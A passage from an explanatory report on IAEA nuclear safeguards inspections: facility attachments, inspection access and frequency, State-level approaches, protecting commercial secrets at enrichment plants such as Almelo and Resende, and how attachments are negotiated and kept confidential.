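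How much an attachment restricts inspectors therefore depends partly on whether the State has an Additional Protocol. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 States with safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, 47 of which had no Additional Protocol in force. In those 47, inspectors can go beyond the strategic points only through design verification, a special inspection or, in the situations that call for one, an ad hoc inspection.

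### Unannounced inspections

Under paragraph 84, the IAEA may carry out a portion of its routine inspections without notice, choosing them by random sampling. The paragraph refers to inspections under paragraph 80, so it does not seem to cover plants with five effective kilograms or less, which receive at most one routine inspection a year.

Random timing lets a few visits cover a long period. Suppose a factory operates 50 weeks a year and the IAEA visits in four weeks chosen at random. If the operator borrows fuel assemblies to fill a gap for one week, the chance that inspectors come that week is 4 in 50, or 8 percent. If the gap lasts ten weeks, the chance of at least one visit is about 60 percent. With a week's notice, the operator could wait to borrow the assemblies until inspectors were due.

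The right has some limits. The IAEA must take account of the State's operating programme and try to minimise practical difficulties for the plant. The operator may also know from the periodic inspection programme that inspectors could come in, for example, March, but not on which day.

The rule that inspectors need not wait for the State's representative matters most on these visits. The short-notice checks on uranium drums depend on it, because if inspectors had to wait at the gate for an official from the capital, the plant could have several hours' notice.

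### When there is no attachment

Inspectors often have more access when a facility has no attachment. Until the subsidiary arrangements specify strategic points, paragraph 76 allows inspectors on ad hoc inspections to go to any location where the initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that nuclear material is present. At the fuel factory, this would include the pellet presses, the furnace, the laboratory and the scrap store. An attachment might later leave one of these off the list for routine visits.

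There is also no formula for the number of ad hoc inspections, because the ceilings in paragraphs 79 and 80 apply only to routine inspection. The IAEA still has a general duty to avoid undue interference and minimize disturbance. A State that wants to protect a commercial process therefore has a reason to complete the attachment quickly. The drafters may have intended this. If a missing attachment had meant no access, a government could have kept inspectors out by negotiating slowly.

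The extra access covers only places where the report or a related inspection indicates nuclear material. If a State declares uranium in three rooms of a building, the ad hoc rule does not by itself give inspectors access to the fourth. The IAEA could ask to see that room during design verification, but INFCIRC/153 provides for those visits "in co-operation with the State". Without an Additional Protocol, a State that refused could force the IAEA into a dispute about whether the room mattered for safeguards.

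The IAEA and a State are also likely to disagree about equipment. Paragraph 74 says in general terms that the IAEA may use surveillance and containment measures. Under paragraph 75, however, the IAEA may install its equipment and use its seals only if the two sides have agreed on them and specified them in the subsidiary arrangements. The IAEA could rely on the general right, while a State could answer that it never agreed to a camera above its powder store. Without an attachment, inspectors may be able to enter more rooms but have no agreed way to monitor them after they leave.

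Without an attachment, some reporting duties also become uncertain. There may be no loss limit to trigger a special report, and no baseline for identifying an unexpected change in containment, which INFCIRC/153 defines by reference to what the arrangements specify.

The ad hoc rule covers changes since the initial report, so it should apply to uranium arriving at a plant that opens long after the agreement entered into force. However, paragraph 76 ends the wider access once "the strategic points have been specified", and it is unclear whether this means the points for that plant. Reading it plant by plant makes more sense, because otherwise a State with one completed attachment could argue that ad hoc access had ended everywhere, including at a new plant where routine inspectors had no strategic points to visit.

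An Additional Protocol reduces these problems because Article 13 lets the IAEA apply the Protocol's measures while any necessary subsidiary arrangements are pending. For example, inspectors can request complementary access to the fourth room before the two sides have settled any further details. Article 13 also covers measures at places that hold no nuclear material, whereas the similar rule in paragraph 40 of INFCIRC/153 is limited to the material in the State's inventory.

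Even a complete attachment does not guarantee access at all times. Under paragraph 76, a State may conclude that unusual circumstances require extended limitations on access. It must then promptly make arrangements with the IAEA that still allow inspectors to do their job, and the Director General must report each arrangement to the Board. A legal right of access also does not give the IAEA the means to enter by force. Hürriyet Daily News reports in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* that the IAEA has had no access to key Iranian facilities since June 2025.

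### State-level approaches and annual plans

The paragraphs on routine inspection deal mainly with individual plants, but a State could use several plants together to make a weapon. Material that is of little use for a weapon in its current form may matter more if the State can enrich it. Since the early 1990s, the IAEA has therefore considered each State's nuclear activities as a whole when planning safeguards. It has called this the "State-level concept" since 2004.

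The plan for a particular country is called a State-level safeguards approach. A group of IAEA staff first works out the ways the State could obtain enough material for a weapon, called acquisition paths. For example, the State might take uranium from the 400-tonne fuel plant and enrich it at a secret plant, or take spent fuel from a reactor and chemically separate the plutonium.

The group then estimates how long each path would take. The IAEA classifies a path as near term if it takes two years or less, medium term if it takes between two and five, and long term if it takes five or more. To make the estimates comparable, it uses a model undeclared plant with standard processing times, which experts from 13 States and the European Commission helped to define. The IAEA sets higher detection goals for short paths and those that involve sensitive material, so they get more verification effort.

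Staff use the goals for each path to set targets for detecting its individual steps. They then choose the inspections and other measures that should meet those targets, and decide how often and how intensively to use them. They try to cover several targets in one visit and consider how close plants are to each other. The same group prepares an annual implementation plan for the State. The Deputy Director General for Safeguards approves the State-level approach after several rounds of internal review.

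Two countries could therefore have identical fuel plants with identical attachments but receive different numbers of inspections. If one also had an enrichment plant, its path from fuel-grade to weapon-grade uranium would probably be shorter, and the IAEA would have more reason to check its fuel plant often. Both fuel plants would still have the same ceiling and the same list of strategic points.

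When the IAEA described the concept to its Board in 2013, a number of member States asked for more information, particularly about how it would apply to States with other types of safeguards agreement. The IAEA held six technical meetings with States between January and July 2014 and then responded at length in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Its assurances suggest what had worried some governments. The IAEA promised that the concept would create no additional rights or obligations and would not change the interpretation of existing ones. It also promised to treat States with the same type of agreement consistently and without discrimination, and to keep the verification of nuclear material accounts at the core of safeguards.

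The text of INFCIRC/153 supports the IAEA on the legal point. Paragraph 81 already allows the inspection effort at a plant to depend on the State's whole fuel cycle and the quality of its accounting system, and its list of criteria is not exhaustive. The State-level plans also operate below the ceilings in paragraph 80. If a plan required 400 inspector-days of routine inspection where the ceiling was 356, the IAEA would have to change the plan, persuade the State and the Board to accept a higher ceiling, or seek a special inspection.

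The concern about equal treatment is harder to dismiss. The factors in the IAEA document include the nature and scope of a State's cooperation and the IAEA's experience of working there. Assessing cooperation takes more judgment than counting effective kilograms. A government might suspect that a poor diplomatic relationship had led to extra inspections, and it would struggle to check, because each approach is an internal IAEA document.

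In 2019, the IAEA itself started a project to make the method more consistent, which led to a revised procedure in 2024 with standard goals and more standardised technical assessments. By mid-2025, it had used the refined method for 45 States. According to the IAEA, almost all of them could expect the same average number of field activities each year or fewer, while a few needed a limited increase. This is evidence against the fear that the concept would bring many more inspections. It is weaker evidence about fairness, because a State could have the same number of visits as before and still receive more than a comparable neighbour.

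All 45 of these States have an Additional Protocol and a "broader conclusion", meaning the IAEA has concluded that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA is still adapting the refined method for States without a broader conclusion. Those cases will be a harder test of equal treatment because they include States about which the IAEA still has questions.

Where the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion, it can combine the measures in the two agreements and often make fewer routine visits. This is called integrated safeguards. According to the JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, 71 of the 75 States with the broader conclusion were under integrated safeguards in 2024.

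States can influence the plans through consultation. The IAEA says it discusses field measures with the national authority while developing an approach, and agrees on practical arrangements in advance. But the State does not sign the approach as it would a facility attachment. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the European Union backed the State-level concept and said it looked forward to further information about it.

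### How much inspection takes place

The latest worldwide totals are for 2025. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 States, based on a video the IAEA showed in November 2026. Inspectors also collected nearly 1,000 samples and verified more than 24,000 seals, and the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras.

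The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 facilities and locations outside facilities in 2024, the most recent year with a published count. The latest available figure for time in the field is from 2023, when inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at such places, according to the head of the safeguards department, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International. The number of places that year was also over 1,300.

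These totals average between two and three activities and about 11 calendar days per location each year. Locations vary widely, since some are hospitals or universities with very little material, while a large plutonium plant needs inspectors for much of the year. Calendar days are not the same as the inspector-days in INFCIRC/153, and the total includes visits that do not count as routine inspections.

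The plant with 4,000 kilograms of plutonium could legally receive up to 1,897 inspector-days a year. If calendar days and inspector-days were roughly equivalent, inspecting seven or eight such plants up to that ceiling would take as much time as inspectors spent in the field worldwide in 2023. The IAEA would need many more inspectors to reach the ceiling at every plant, so its staff and budget often keep inspections below the legal limit.

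Instruments such as cameras and seals make up some of the difference because they work between visits without using any inspector-days, and some systems send their data to the IAEA remotely. In 2024 and 2025, the IAEA approved the routine use of remote data transmission at reactors in the United Arab Emirates and relied on remote monitoring in Ukraine, where the war had affected inspectors' access to some plants. It also authorised the use of deep-learning software to analyse surveillance images at seven Canadian facilities, which substantially reduces the time inspectors spend reviewing them.

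## How do attachments protect commercial secrets?

Confining routine inspectors to strategic points keeps them out of much of a plant. This does not protect a secret in a step that nuclear material passes through, because inspectors have to account for the material there. INFCIRC/153 therefore contains further protections, which the State and the IAEA turn into specific arrangements for each plant.

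### The tools in INFCIRC/153

At a State's request, the IAEA may draw a *special material balance area* around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Suppose the fuel factory has developed a new way of baking pellets and does not want outsiders to see the furnace. The furnace room becomes a separate area, and inspectors check the uranium as it enters and leaves. If 1,000 kilograms go in during a month, 990 come out as good pellets and 9 come out as scrap, the inspectors ask about the remaining kilogram. They do not need to know how hot the furnace is or how long the pellets stay in it.

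To keep this privacy, the factory has to weigh and analyse pellets at two points where they might otherwise have passed through unmeasured.

Drawings of the furnace may be as sensitive as the furnace itself. INFCIRC/153 limits the IAEA to the minimum information it needs. If the State asks, the IAEA must also be prepared to examine particularly sensitive design information on the State's premises. The State can then keep the documents, as long as inspectors can easily look at them again. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) suggests storing them at the plant under both IAEA and State seals, which prevents the operator from secretly replacing a drawing between visits and the inspectors from secretly copying one.

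The IAEA must also take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It may not pass on what it learns to any State, organisation or person except the Board and those IAEA staff who need the information for their safeguards work, and they may receive only as much as the task requires.

An inspector bound by confidentiality will still remember what a machine looked like. The State can also partly protect itself against this by objecting to any inspector the IAEA proposes, such as one from a country with a competing manufacturer. The IAEA must then propose someone else, but the Director General can refer repeated refusals to the Board if they would impede inspections.

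These protections are probably enough for a fuel factory. Enrichment plants are a harder case because their most secret equipment is also what an operator could misuse to make weapons material.

### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

A centrifuge enrichment plant spins uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed inside tall cylinders. Each centrifuge separates the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238 only slightly, so pipes link many centrifuges into a *cascade* that repeats the step until the gas reaches the desired enrichment. The centrifuges' design is valuable to competitors and to anyone who wants to make a weapon. In INFCIRC/640 (2005), an expert group appointed by the IAEA's Director General noted that inspectorates themselves prefer to keep their inspectors away from such know-how.

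Even with a special material balance area around the cascade hall, an operator could bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it and take it out again, and the accounts for the declared uranium would still balance. The operator could also rearrange the pipes to produce highly enriched uranium. The expert group estimated that an existing plant might make enough for one weapon in as little as a few months.

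Inspectors therefore wanted to enter the halls, and the owners resisted. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview published by the US national laboratory PNNL, former IAEA inspector Demetrius Perricos recalls that the enrichment plant at Almelo, in the Netherlands, refused to let inspectors in. He said that inspectors who stayed outside could give no assurance about diversion or higher enrichment. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that such disagreements delayed a common approach for over a decade.

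The project that ended the deadlock in the early 1980s included Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany, along with the IAEA and Euratom, the European body that runs its own nuclear inspections. The British, Dutch and West German governments were partners in a joint enrichment programme, but they struggled to agree on a position. By late 1981, Walker found, the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would carry out a threat to conclude a facility attachment for Almelo on their own. Their fear is understandable, since access to one plant could have exposed technology that the partners shared.

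*Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), a paper written for the project, shows how the participants approached the problem for a planned American plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. The team began with what inspectors would have to confirm: that the declared flows and stocks were correct, that nobody could be making highly enriched uranium, and that nobody could be making more low-enriched uranium than the operator reported. They considered the second most important because only it involved material that someone could use directly in a weapon.

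Gordon and colleagues then worked out which steps in each kind of cheating an inspector might detect from inside the process building. Access to the building could help inspectors find signs that the machines were producing highly enriched uranium, but it would not help them detect the removal of the finished product. The team combined possible instruments, locations and working methods into 290 options, then narrowed these to 84 feasible ones and finally to 10 for detailed study.

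Under one of the working methods, plant staff would have carried a sealed radiation detector through the hall while the inspector waited outside. This would have disclosed very little and required no significant advance notice, because staff would not have had to hide anything from the inspector first. But the inspector would have needed a way to verify remotely where the detector had been and whether staff had used it correctly. The team judged this the most technically difficult method and thought it might not be feasible.

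The project settled on *limited frequency unannounced access*, under which inspectors enter the cascade hall a limited number of times a year without announcing the date. It applies to plants with a declared enrichment of 5 percent or less. Inside the hall, inspectors look for signs of enrichment above the declared level. Outside it, they verify the uranium entering and leaving the plant. At commercial centrifuge plants, the IAEA aims to have every receipt and shipment available for checking and to verify at least 20 percent of the flow, chosen at random.

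The number of visits to the hall depends on the plant's design and operation. According to the IAEA's 2019 guide, inspectors usually visit enrichment plants monthly, make random unannounced inspections several times a year, or do both. The operator also has a short time to prepare after inspectors ask to enter. In the dispute over Brazil's Resende plant, this was reportedly two hours (Squassoni and Fite, *Brazil as Litmus Test*, 2005).

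In two hours, staff can cover a sensitive component or put away a drawing. They might also have time to disconnect a small cylinder and wheel it out. They would probably not have time to rebuild the pipework of a cascade, and they would find it very hard to remove every trace of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can collect such traces by wiping surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory then measures the enrichment of individual particles. The IAEA has used this technique in cascade halls since 1996.

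Inspectors in the hall also take radiation readings and check seals. They look for added valves, new points for withdrawing gas, pipes missing from the design information, and changes to the declared layout. They can do this without seeing inside a centrifuge. The IAEA recommends fixed inspection routes that give a view of the necessary piping but keep proprietary equipment out of sight. An operator should consider curtains or covers only where restricting access to the location cannot protect the secret. This preference makes sense because inspectors who find a curtain beside a pipe cannot tell what else is behind it.

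### Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende

Covers were the main issue at Resende, about 100 kilometres from Rio de Janeiro, where a Brazilian state company was building a commercial enrichment plant with centrifuges designed by the navy. The IAEA already inspected ten other centrifuge facilities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). When its inspectors arrived at Resende in April 2004, however, Brazil barred them from viewing many of the centrifuge components. Arms Control Today reported that they could only visit the plant's surroundings and monitor uranium arriving and leaving.

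Brazil said its centrifuges used two magnetic bearings where other designs used one, and that this gave it a commercial advantage. It reportedly feared that two hours would be too short to hide the bearings before each visit, so it wanted permanent screens. In EBC's *Foreign ministry releases note uranium plant and refutes comparison rogue states* (2004), the foreign ministry argued that the proposed procedures would still give complete control over the material produced, including its enrichment. It added that ABACC, the joint inspectorate of Brazil and Argentina, had already accepted them.

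The IAEA needed to establish that nobody was diverting uranium or enriching it above the declared level. Records of what went in and out were not enough, for the same reason as at Almelo. The inspectors had to see how the pipes connected the centrifuges to each other and to the points for feeding and withdrawing gas, but they did not have to see the bearings.

The two sides moved towards this distinction in the autumn. Arms Control Today's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reported that inspectors who visited on 19 October could view pipes and valves, while Brazil kept other components hidden. The inspectors returned in mid-November to verify the plant's design. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact* (2004), a spokeswoman said the IAEA was still assessing how it would inspect the plant.

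Squassoni and Fite describe an apparent settlement in which Brazil could cover the bearings in the plant's first module, which would have four cascades, but had to redesign the centrifuge casings for later modules. Presumably the new casings would hide the bearings, so inspectors could look at a whole machine without learning the secret. The plan also included extra seals or cameras at key points where gas entered and left the cascades. IAEA officials were reportedly confident that the approach was adequate.

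Critics had attacked the screens before the two sides reached this agreement. Palmer and Milhollin warned in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (*Science*, 22 October 2004) that Brazil could connect screened centrifuges to a hidden supply of uranium and build up a stock of enriched material while the plant appeared merely inefficient. For several years the IAEA had allowed the navy to shield centrifuges at a pilot plant, but Palmer and Milhollin thought this was a poor precedent because a large plant could have much more material unaccounted for. Inspectors who could measure only inputs and outputs would struggle to judge whether the amount was reasonable.

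The settlement addresses part of this criticism, because a hidden supply is much harder to connect if inspectors can follow all the pipes and cameras cover the feed points. But it does not show how much enrichment the machines could do at full capacity. Squassoni and Fite note that critics made the same complaint about the Hexapartite approach in general, because the IAEA did not verify the capacity of individual centrifuges. Removing the screens at Resende would probably not have closed this gap, since an inspector cannot determine a centrifuge's performance by looking at its bearings.

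Figures from Palmer and Milhollin help show the size of the problem. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. It takes about 3,500 units to turn 3,000 kilograms of uranium feed into enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, and somewhat more than 2,000 to bring the same feed to 3.5 percent, the level for Brazil's power reactors. Suppose a plant declares a capacity of 20,000 units a year but can reach 22,500. The extra 2,500 units could enrich an undeclared 3,000 kilograms of feed to reactor grade, which is more than half the work for a bomb. Wipe samples from the hall's surfaces would reveal nothing unusual, because the undeclared product would have the same enrichment as the declared one.

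Palmer and Milhollin also argued that Iran could demand whatever Brazil obtained, since the NPT gave no legal ground for treating them differently. This objection was stronger against full screening than against the settlement, because a State that invoked the Resende precedent would have to let inspectors see the pipes and valves, and would have to redesign its casings if it wanted to build further modules.

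They also thought Brazil was probably hiding where its centrifuge design had come from, and they pointed to evidence that a former employee of a German centrifuge manufacturer had helped the programme. If they were right, a protection for commercial secrets also concealed an illicit transfer of technology. The settlement did not require the IAEA to find out. The agency could check for diversion without knowing whether Brazil's bearings were a valuable invention or a copy, so it had no need to test Brazil's claim that they were secret.

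### Managed access

The arrangements at Resende applied to a plant that the IAEA would inspect repeatedly. Complementary access under the Additional Protocol can take inspectors to places without a facility attachment, and the owners of these places have secrets too. The preamble to the Protocol, as published by the UK government (2024), repeats the duty of confidentiality in INFCIRC/153 and adds technological secrets to it.

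The Protocol also provides for *managed access*. If the State asks for it, the IAEA and the State must arrange the visit to protect commercially sensitive information, to prevent the spread of knowledge that would help someone make nuclear weapons, or to meet safety or physical security requirements. But the arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from doing what is necessary for "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The State can indicate in advance where it may want managed access.

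Suppose the IAEA asks to visit a laboratory next to the fuel factory, where engineers are developing a new alloy for fuel rods. Its written notice must give the reason for the visit and the planned activities. If the reason given is that the IAEA suspects someone is processing undeclared uranium, the staff could cover the furnace controls and switch off their computer screens. Inspectors could still walk through the room, take radiation readings and wipe surfaces for particles. If the staff wanted to cover an entire bench, they would have to offer another way to show that it held no uranium, such as letting an inspector hold a detector against the cover.

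The United States has a procedure for settling such details beforehand. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subsidiary arrangements* (2008; 15 CFR 784.5), the US government may conclude a general arrangement with the IAEA for these visits. It will also negotiate an arrangement to establish managed access procedures for a specific declared location, either at the location's request or if the government considers it necessary. The government and the IAEA decide the form and content of this second arrangement case by case, in consultation with the location.

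This gives the business a larger role than INFCIRC/153 does. If it asks, the business may help prepare for the negotiations and observe them as far as practicable. The owner or operator can also withhold consent to a visit even when such an arrangement exists. A business could therefore spend months helping to decide what inspectors may see and then refuse to admit them. The government would then need another legal way to get them in.

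### From the question to the disclosure

Centrifuge halls and managed access involve the same order of work. The two sides first state the question that the inspector must answer, and then look for the smallest disclosure that answers it. If they began with a list of the owner's secrets, they might protect all of them and leave the inspector with no useful evidence. The examples in this table follow that order:

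| Question | What the inspector needs | What the owner can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Is uranium missing from the factory's secret furnace? | Measurements on both sides of the furnace, and an empty furnace at the stocktaking | Temperatures, timings and the furnace's design |
| Has a plant enriched uranium above the declared level? | Particle samples, radiation readings and a view of the piping | Bearings and other internal parts of the centrifuges |
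| Is anyone feeding undeclared uranium into a cascade? | A view of all connections, and cameras or seals at the feed and withdrawal points | The same internal parts |
| Does a laboratory contain undeclared uranium? | Particle samples and radiation readings throughout the room | Computer screens, settings and product designs |
| Could the centrifuges do more work than the operator declares? | Reliable evidence of their performance | Very little, because their performance may itself be the secret |

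The last row shows a limit of the method. It works well when inspectors need to check something other than the secret, such as the uranium in a furnace or the pipes around a centrifuge. If they need to check the secret itself, the owner has to disclose it or the inspectors have to accept some uncertainty. (Checks on an AI developer could raise the same problem if evaluators needed to examine the model weights themselves.) At some enrichment plants, the IAEA compares the enrichment work implied by the declared uranium with the plant's designed capacity. This can reveal inconsistent figures, but it is less effective if the operator has also understated the designed capacity.

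Inspections may also leave a gap if the two sides choose too narrow a question for them to answer. The visits to cascade halls were designed to detect enrichment above the declared level. Watching the centrifuges does little to catch an operator that makes extra uranium at the declared level, because the process looks the same. In 1981, Gordon and colleagues treated the enriching operation as relevant to detecting highly enriched uranium but not excess low-enriched uranium, for which an inspector would have to look for unreported cylinders or changes to the equipment.

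The IAEA has since added measures against undeclared feed points and cylinders, including instruments that measure the flow and enrichment of gas in the pipes. It has also recognised that some plants could produce enough material for a weapon sooner than it had assumed. Such changes can require inspectors to see or measure something the original arrangement allowed the owner to hide. Adding a camera or an instrument to an existing plant may also be expensive.

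## Who negotiates an attachment, and who may read it?

The IAEA negotiates a facility attachment with the government of the plant's country or, in the European Union, with the European Commission. The company that runs the plant is not a party, although it supplies most of the information and has to comply with the attachment. INFCIRC/153 gives operators no part in the negotiations, so their influence depends on national or European law. Normally, only the IAEA, the authorities and the operator have access to the finished text.

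### From questionnaire to signature

The NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards* gives the clearest public account of the process. It describes the process in the United States, where the IAEA first selects a plant from a list, but the later steps should be much the same elsewhere.

Suppose the fuel factory from the earlier examples is in the United States, and the IAEA selects it for inspection on 10 March. The government has 45 days, until 24 April, to submit the design information. By 30 April it must also report what nuclear material the factory holds.

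The operator does most of this work by filling in the IAEA's design information questionnaire with the NRC's help. The federal rule *Facilities* (eCFR, 10 CFR 75.10) requires enough detail for officials to choose the balance areas and measurement points, plan the stocktaking, and decide where to combine seals with cameras. If the factory wrote only that it keeps powder in building 2, officials could not tell how many doors the IAEA would need to seal.

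The operator can influence the attachment through its answers to the questionnaire. It may identify a process step as commercially sensitive and propose a special material balance area around it, as the factory might for its furnace. It must also explain where it would need to manage inspectors' access, and list the health and safety rules they would have to follow. The operator leaves classified information out of its answers. If the IAEA needs proprietary information, federal agencies decide case by case how to provide it securely.

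IAEA staff examine the questionnaire and may visit the factory to clarify or check the answers. They then propose a safeguards approach similar to those at comparable plants in other countries, which may not match how the factory already keeps its accounts for the NRC. If the factory has always been a single area and the IAEA wants three, the accountants will have to start recording every transfer from the feed store to the process area.

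The operator, the NRC, other federal agencies and the IAEA then negotiate the details for the plant in a series of meetings, according to the NRC's answers to common questions about IAEA safeguards. They try to limit the effect on the plant's operations. They also settle practical matters, such as where to put the IAEA's equipment and where inspectors will have an office and storage cabinets.

The IAEA then installs and tests its equipment, while inspectors visit under ad hoc arrangements. The government and the IAEA sign the attachment only after both have approved and tested the approach. Testing first can reveal problems that a drawing doesn't show, such as a crane blocking a camera's view. It also makes the 90-day target in INFCIRC/153 look optimistic for a complicated plant.

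An attachment can be amended after it is signed, because plants change. If the factory adds a second powder store, it sends the NRC the new design information. The government and the IAEA then amend the attachment by exchanging notes, and the NRC amends the licence if necessary.

### What the operator can and cannot do

Under 10 CFR 75.15, the NRC must give an American operator a reasonable opportunity to take part in developing the attachment, and to review and comment on the text before the United States agrees to it. The same applies to amendments. The operator also receives a copy of the completed document. These rights are subject to any constraints in the US agreement with the IAEA.

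However, the operator has no veto. If it does not accept a licence amendment that puts the attachment into effect, the NRC can impose the change by order. An operator that dislikes a proposed camera above its powder store therefore has to persuade American officials before they agree to the text. The US rules for Additional Protocol visits give the facility's side more power, because they allow an owner to withhold consent.

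The NRC is also responsible for representing its licensees' concerns about proprietary information and the effects on plant operations. It therefore speaks for the operator during the negotiations and regulates the operator afterwards. One advantage is that officials who will have to enforce an arrangement have a reason to make it workable. But the operator depends on those officials to decide which of its objections are worth raising with the IAEA.

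Few companies have been through the procedure. In December 2020 the US list had close to 300 facilities, of which the IAEA had selected about 20 for inspection since 1980. Twelve of those selected held NRC licences, but the IAEA had selected no NRC licensee since 2010. At the time, inspectors were visiting only one American facility, a government storage vault at Savannah River. The rules are therefore better evidence of the operator's formal rights than of how much its comments change the attachment.

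### Euratom's separate provisions

In the European Union, both the IAEA and the European Commission, acting for Euratom, inspect nuclear plants. The operator deals with the Commission first. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) requires the operator to declare the plant's "basic technical characteristics" on a questionnaire for that type of installation. The Commission's inspectors have six months to send initial observations or ask for more information.

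The Commission then adopts *particular safeguard provisions* for the installation. These cover many of the same subjects as an IAEA attachment, including balance areas, measurement points, records and stocktaking. For a reactor, fuel plant or similar installation, the Commission issues them as a decision addressed to the operator, so no national regulator has to write them into a licence.

The Commission must consult the operator and the member State closely and take account of operational and technical constraints, but it makes the final decision on most points. The operator has more power over seals and cameras, because their use must follow arrangements agreed with it. The operator can claim back the costs of special services only after agreeing them with the Commission. A member State may ask for a revision of the provisions, but the regulation gives the operator no equivalent right.

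The European Commission's *Guidelines for the application of Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005* (2005), written for the previous regulation, describe how the Commission consulted operators and States when it updated existing provisions. It sent each operator and State the relevant parts of the draft before adoption and the final version afterwards, and held meetings if necessary. Where an installation had no particular provisions, the regulation's general rules applied. The Commission also let operators keep especially sensitive design information at the installation under a safeguards seal.

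A plant's European provisions depend partly on its IAEA attachment. The Council of the European Union's *Statement by the Council and the Commission* (2025) calls an up-to-date attachment an important element in deciding on up-to-date provisions. The Commission may therefore have difficulty completing the provisions if negotiations with the IAEA stall.

The regional authority can also act as an intermediary between the IAEA and the operator during inspections. A 1979 text on safeguards in Britain, then a Euratom member, provided for joint teams at the most sensitive plants. Inspectors from both organisations would collect a common set of data, and each organisation would draw its own conclusions. Requests to the operator would normally go through the Euratom inspector, although an IAEA inspector could come along whenever the IAEA thought it necessary. This spares the operator duplicate requests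 but gives the IAEA less direct contact with the people who run the plant.

### How long it takes

Negotiations in the same British case took nearly five times the 90 days that INFCIRC/153 allows. The safeguards agreement between the United Kingdom, Euratom and the IAEA entered into force on 14 August 1978. The European Commission sent the subsidiary arrangements to the Council for approval 443 days later, on 31 October 1979, with its *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979). The parties still had to negotiate the attachments for individual plants.

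Part of the difficulty was the method for calculating inspection effort. Negotiators had worked it out in 1971 and 1972 for the agreement covering Euratom's members without nuclear weapons, and by 1979 it no longer fitted the way the two inspectorates worked together. Updating it would have affected the earlier agreement too, and the Commission feared this might endanger compromises that had taken "lengthy and difficult discussions" to reach, so it wrote a new method for Britain and left the old text alone. Reopening one technical point can put others at risk, even in documents meant to be easy to amend.

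Some delays begin before negotiations start. In its report for 2012, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment in 2013, the IAEA said that several States had not provided information required by their subsidiary arrangements, such as design information. It had also not received timely responses from 71 States when it asked for safeguards information or clarification. Many of those requests must have concerned other matters, so the 71 States did not necessarily lack attachments, but the figure suggests that the IAEA often has to wait for the kind of information it would use to draft one.

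National authorities may also be too weak to handle the work. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) said that some States still had no national system for nuclear material accounting, and that others had authorities without the necessary legal powers, resources, technical skills or independence from operators. Such an authority would struggle to check a questionnaire, let alone negotiate over the answers.

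New types of plant may take longer still. IAEA officials and other specialists told the US Government Accountability Office that developing safeguards approaches for them could be complex, costly and time-consuming. The IAEA can base its approach for an ordinary fuel factory on what it does at similar factories, but it has much less to draw on for a reactor of a new design.

The European Union has responded by involving inspectors earlier. Under the new regulation, developers of reactors and similar installations must submit a preliminary declaration once they have defined the main design options. Newcleo, a French company developing a lead-cooled reactor, has begun this process, according to World Nuclear News' *Newcleo submits SMR design for Euratom safeguards review*. Moving a doorway or leaving room for a camera should be cheaper at this stage than after construction. Early discussions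 may still leave much to negotiate, because the attachment has to fit the plant as built.

The number of missing or outdated attachments is harder to find. The 2018 report counts 721 facilities under safeguards, and its table of contents has headings for inspections, staff and costs by State, but none for attachments. The IAEA does not appear to publish a current count. In January 2025 the European Commission was still working with the IAEA towards up-to-date attachments for "all installations in the Community for which this is relevant", but did not say how many needed one. Euratom's main agreement with the IAEA had by then been in force for almost 48 years, so the backlog cannot be due only to the system being new.

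### Who can read the finished text

Anyone can read the model General Part, but not the attachment for a particular plant. Under the confidentiality rule in INFCIRC/153, the only people within the IAEA who may read an attachment are the Board and the staff who need it. National officials also have a copy, as does the operator in the United States. Since the Board does not approve attachments, its members presumably have little reason to read one unless a dispute arises.

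That rule binds the IAEA. A government could presumably publish its own attachments if the operator and the IAEA had no objection, but none appears to have done so.

Governments have good reasons for keeping attachments confidential. An attachment shows where a plant measures its nuclear material and probably where inspectors rely on a seal or a camera. Someone planning a theft could use it to find a route with fewer checks. A competitor could also learn from a special material balance area which room contains the valuable process, even if the attachment doesn't describe what happens inside.

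Secrecy may also make the negotiators more candid. An operator is more likely to admit that one of its scales is unreliable if the admission will not be published. A government may accept an unusual arrangement for one plant more easily if other States cannot cite it as a precedent. Critics feared that Iran would cite the arrangement at Resende in this way.

But the argument about precedents can also support publication. If two countries have similar plants and one has obtained much weaker access terms, other States have a legitimate interest in knowing. Outsiders currently have to trust the IAEA's assurance that it treats States consistently. They also cannot judge whether a plant's strategic points are adequate without knowing what they are.

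The British arrangements of 1979 show what readers could learn. The draft carried a "restricted" marking, but the Commission's historical archives have since opened the file. It includes planned inspection effort for several example plants, though not the attachments for real ones. One example is a factory making mixed plutonium and uranium fuel, with a stock and a yearly throughput of 300 kilograms of plutonium. The plan gives the IAEA 500 inspector-days a year there. Under the formula in INFCIRC/153, the ceiling would be:

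30 × √300 ≈ 520 inspector-days

The plan was therefore close to the legal maximum, unlike the 1985 plan for a uranium fuel factory. According to a note to the example, 100 of the 500 days were for certain additional strategic points, a figure "not based on calculations" or on the characteristics of the plants. Readers can now question whether that fifth of the planned effort had a sound technical basis, which in 1979 was possible only for people with access to the restricted text.

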